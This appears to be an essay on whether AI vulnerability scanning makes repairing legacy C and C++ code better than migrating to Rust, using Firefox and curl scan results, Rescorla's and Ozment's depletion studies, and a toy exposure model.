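Attackers used to need considerable skill to turn a flaw into a working attack. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), the OpenAI model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote 948 working exploits that gave an attacker more control over the machine. Fixes can help attackers too, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. Mozilla found signs that GLM-5.3 could use a Firefox patch to attack copies that had not been updated, according to Antipov's *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026).

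A supplier's switch to Rust today does not protect people whose devices will keep running the old code. Even a prompt repair may harm them if it reveals to attackers a flaw that the devices' owners can never fix. But by July, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws credited to AI.

### "The defects are finite"

Mozilla took the most optimistic view after Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox. Its *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert work on finding it. Defenders had to rely largely on automatic tools that missed flaws a good human researcher could find. Mozilla has seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot, so it expects defenders to be able to find every flaw.

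If that is right, repair has an advantage over migration. Mozilla has used Rust for years but cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++. An AI scan can look for every kind of flaw, including those Rust does not prevent, and it leaves working code in place. Catanzaro changed position on unsafe languages for much the same reason.

何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that Firefox's team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier. But a flood of flaw reports can also attract people to repair a program instead of leaving it. By late November, curl, which is written in C, had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and Stenberg thinks many of the newcomers had help from AI.

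Mozilla itself says this could go wrong if AI writes code too complex for people to understand, because new flaws could then become harder to find at the same rate as the tools improve.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

Mozilla's argument depends on how many latent flaws there are. If developers can find and fix nearly all of them, users have little reason to leave old code. If the flaws are practically endless, attackers can always find one that developers missed, and only replacing or removing the code will help.

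People were arguing about this long before AI could find flaws. In a paper from 2004, published in a journal the next year, the security specialist Eric Rescorla doubted that hunting for flaws did any good. Suppose that a well-meaning researcher finds one. Publishing it with a fix leads to attacks on everyone who is slow to install the fix, at a cost *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing *C*<sub>priv</sub>, before the flaw comes out and the public attacks follow anyway. If *p* is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, publishing reduces the expected harm only when

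*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

If the public attacks would cost $100,000 and the secret ones $25,000, *p* must be above 80%. In a program with endless flaws, *p* is close to zero because two people will rarely find the same one.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla examined 1,391 flaws from a US government database to see whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. He found no reliable sign that people were finding fewer flaws as the software aged in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Even with assumptions chosen to favor flaw hunting, half of the flaws survived for about 2.5 to 3.5 years. Rescorla concluded that some of the effort spent on finding flaws should go into faster patching, which reduces *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

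One critic objected that people who look for bugs tend to find the same ones. Rescorla (2004) replied on a mailing list that nobody had studied this enough.

The database was a poor source for the age of flaws because it often left out older affected versions. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by checking the source code of OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority. They identified 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 were already in the code when that period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The best-fitting model implied that 67.6% of the older flaws had been found, which would leave about 42.

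The old code had not gone away, since at least 61% of the lines in the final version were unchanged from the first. This is good evidence that people can deplete the flaws in a program without replacing it. But the process was slow, and half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had earlier reported a faster decline in a smaller data set, but Ozment, who wrote it, later withdrew that estimate.

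Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws. If researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD, reports would have fallen too. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell with the number of fixes, so a count of fixes may partly measure effort.

### What repeated AI scans found

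AI allows a better test because people can rescan the same code with similar effort. Echo gave its three models the same code and instructions. After it removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. All three models found one of these issues, two models found another 20, and only one model found each of the other 100. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports similarly low agreement among AI security tools.

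Echo's numbers allow a rough estimate of how many issues the models missed. If the projects contained 288 such issues and each model had an independent one-in-six chance of finding each one, then on average 100 would be found by exactly one model, 20 by two, about one by all three and 167 by none. The first three figures match Echo's results almost exactly, so the three models together may have found only about 40% of the issues. The estimate of 288 is too high if the models specialize in different kinds of flaw, and too low if some issues are hard for every model.

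The low overlap is a problem for a defender who uses one model, but attackers will run more than one scan. If each scan has an independent one-in-six chance of finding a given flaw, nine scans have an 81% chance of finding it, just enough to justify publishing in the example above. Because a scan costs $22, Rescorla's assumption that attackers will rarely find the same flaw looks much weaker than in 2004.

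Firefox shows no clear sign of running out of flaws. An older Claude model found 22, Mythos Preview then found 271, and GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81. Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167, according to News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026). Of these, 108 were high-severity and none were critical (Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026)).

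These figures are not directly comparable, because the models differed and the 167 include flaws from every source. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) also explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error it finds internally, instead of grouping them under one CVE. The figures do show that a very productive scan in April still missed many flaws.

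curl is a much smaller program, and its developers have let several AI systems search it:

| Scan in 2026 | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 when Stenberg reported it |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | At least 5 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, December | 25 | Not yet assessed |

The June and November figures come from Stenberg's weekly emails of June 12 and November 14. Other people were also searching for flaws. The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and on December 5 Stenberg had another 19 ready to announce.

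Almost all of these flaws were minor, but one in the October release, a use-after-free, was of high severity. With a good deal of bad luck, it could have let an attacker run code. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, notes that curl had published only two others that serious since 2021. Anthropic found the flaw months after the Mythos Preview scan. Serious flaws in curl therefore seem to be rare, but a clean scan does not prove there are none.

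Stenberg has suggested a better test than counting flaws, which is to check their age. If tools are finding nearly all of them, the flaws they report should soon all be recent. In April, when he published *Approaching zero bugs?*, the average age of curl's flaws had not begun to fall. One reader commented that by the end of the year serious reports would again be occasional, with more minor ones in the background, which was a good prediction for curl.

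### A model with 1,000 flaws

The number of flaws in software matters less if attackers reach them faster than developers repair them. A simple model with made-up numbers can show how the number of flaws interacts with the relative speed of attackers and developers.

A program starts with 1,000 latent flaws. Each year its developers replace 5% of the code with flaw-free code. Defenders then find a share of the flaws they don't yet know about, and repair the known ones up to a yearly limit. Attackers independently find a share *a* of the flaws each year, so after *t* years they know about 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*t*</sup> of those still unfixed. Users install each fix about five weeks (a tenth of a year) after its release, and attackers can use the flaw until then.

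With fast discovery, for example, replacement leaves 950 flaws in the first year, and defenders find half of them, 475. If they can repair only 100, 850 remain, and attackers know of about 85. If they can repair all 475, 475 remain, and attackers know of about 48.

In the table, one flaw that attackers can use for one year counts as an exposure of 1. Total exposure is the number of unfixed flaws known to attackers at the end of each year, summed over the first ten years, plus the waiting time for every fix.

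| | Slow discovery | Fast discovery, same limit | Fast discovery, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share defenders find each year | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Share attackers find each year | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Repairs possible each year | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Unfixed flaws after five years | 457 | 321 | 24 |
| Of these, known to attackers | 44 | 132 | 10 |
| Exposure over ten years | About 430 | About 890 | About 250 |
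| Exposure if users take a year to install fixes | About 900 | About 1,600 | About 1,060 |

If the repair limit stays the same, faster discovery leaves fewer flaws after five years, but three times as many that attackers know about. Over ten years, it doubles the exposure. If the limit is raised to 500, the same faster discovery improves the outcome. Whether faster discovery helps therefore depends on repair capacity, as long as users install fixes quickly.

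When users take a year to install fixes, even the higher limit gives a worse result than slow discovery. The developers repair nearly everything, but attackers learn about each flaw from its fix, which most users have not yet installed. The result therefore depends on the whole time from discovery to an installed fix.

In the model's fast case, with a limit of 100 and quick installation, doubling repairs reduces exposure more than doubling migration. Doubling the number of repairs cuts exposure from about 890 to about 380, while doubling the share of code replaced each year cuts it to about 600. Replacement looks even worse in practice, because new code is rarely free of flaws and rewriting another 5% of a large program every year is a lot of work.

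Exposure also depends on whether attackers have the tools. If only defenders became faster, exposure would fall to about 260 even with 100 repairs a year. This is the reasoning behind giving defenders new models first, but the advantage lasts only until attackers have similar ones.

These results could reverse if the program started with more flaws. If it had 10,000 instead of 1,000, more than half would remain after five years, even with 500 repairs a year. Whether developers can exhaust the stock therefore depends on how many flaws they can repair, and a number that Mozilla could handle might be too many for a volunteer.

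The model leaves out new flaws. If developers added 50 a year, the program in the last column would never have fewer than about 48 unfixed flaws. A safer language for new code would reduce that number, so Rust remains useful even if AI removes the flaws in the old C++. The model also overstates the danger of published fixes, because attackers never use most of the flaws they could.

How far AI can raise the repair limit is in dispute. In 1Password's test, only 26% of AI patches fixed the flaw cleanly. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes a review that criticized the test because it sometimes told models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. The review found that 86% of the patches it examined blocked the attack supplied with the flaw, which is a much easier standard to meet than fixing the flaw cleanly.

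### A browser, a plugin and a router

Firefox is closest to the last column. Mozilla can move engineers to security work, and most copies of the browser update themselves. Since September, Mozilla has also released new versions more often, which shortens the wait for fixes. For a browser, fixing flaws in bulk probably makes rewriting old code less necessary, although the October figures suggest the repairs are far from finished.

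A WordPress plugin may have only a few thousand lines of code, so it probably has few flaws. An AI could find most of them in a day, and a competent programmer might fix them in a week, but the plugin may no longer have a programmer. If WordPress supplies the fixes through its AI project and gets sites to install them, the plugin could do as well as a browser. Otherwise, faster discovery mostly helps attackers, and site owners should switch to a plugin that someone maintains, though they need not leave PHP.

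The repair limit makes no difference to a router that never gets updates. In the fast-discovery case, defenders find 97% of the original flaws within five years. If the manufacturer fixes those flaws in newer routers that share the same code, each fix may show attackers how to break into the old one. Only replacing the old router helps, and AI has not made that faster. An internet provider that owns its customers' routers can replace them on its own schedule, but someone who bought a router in a shop may never hear that it is vulnerable.
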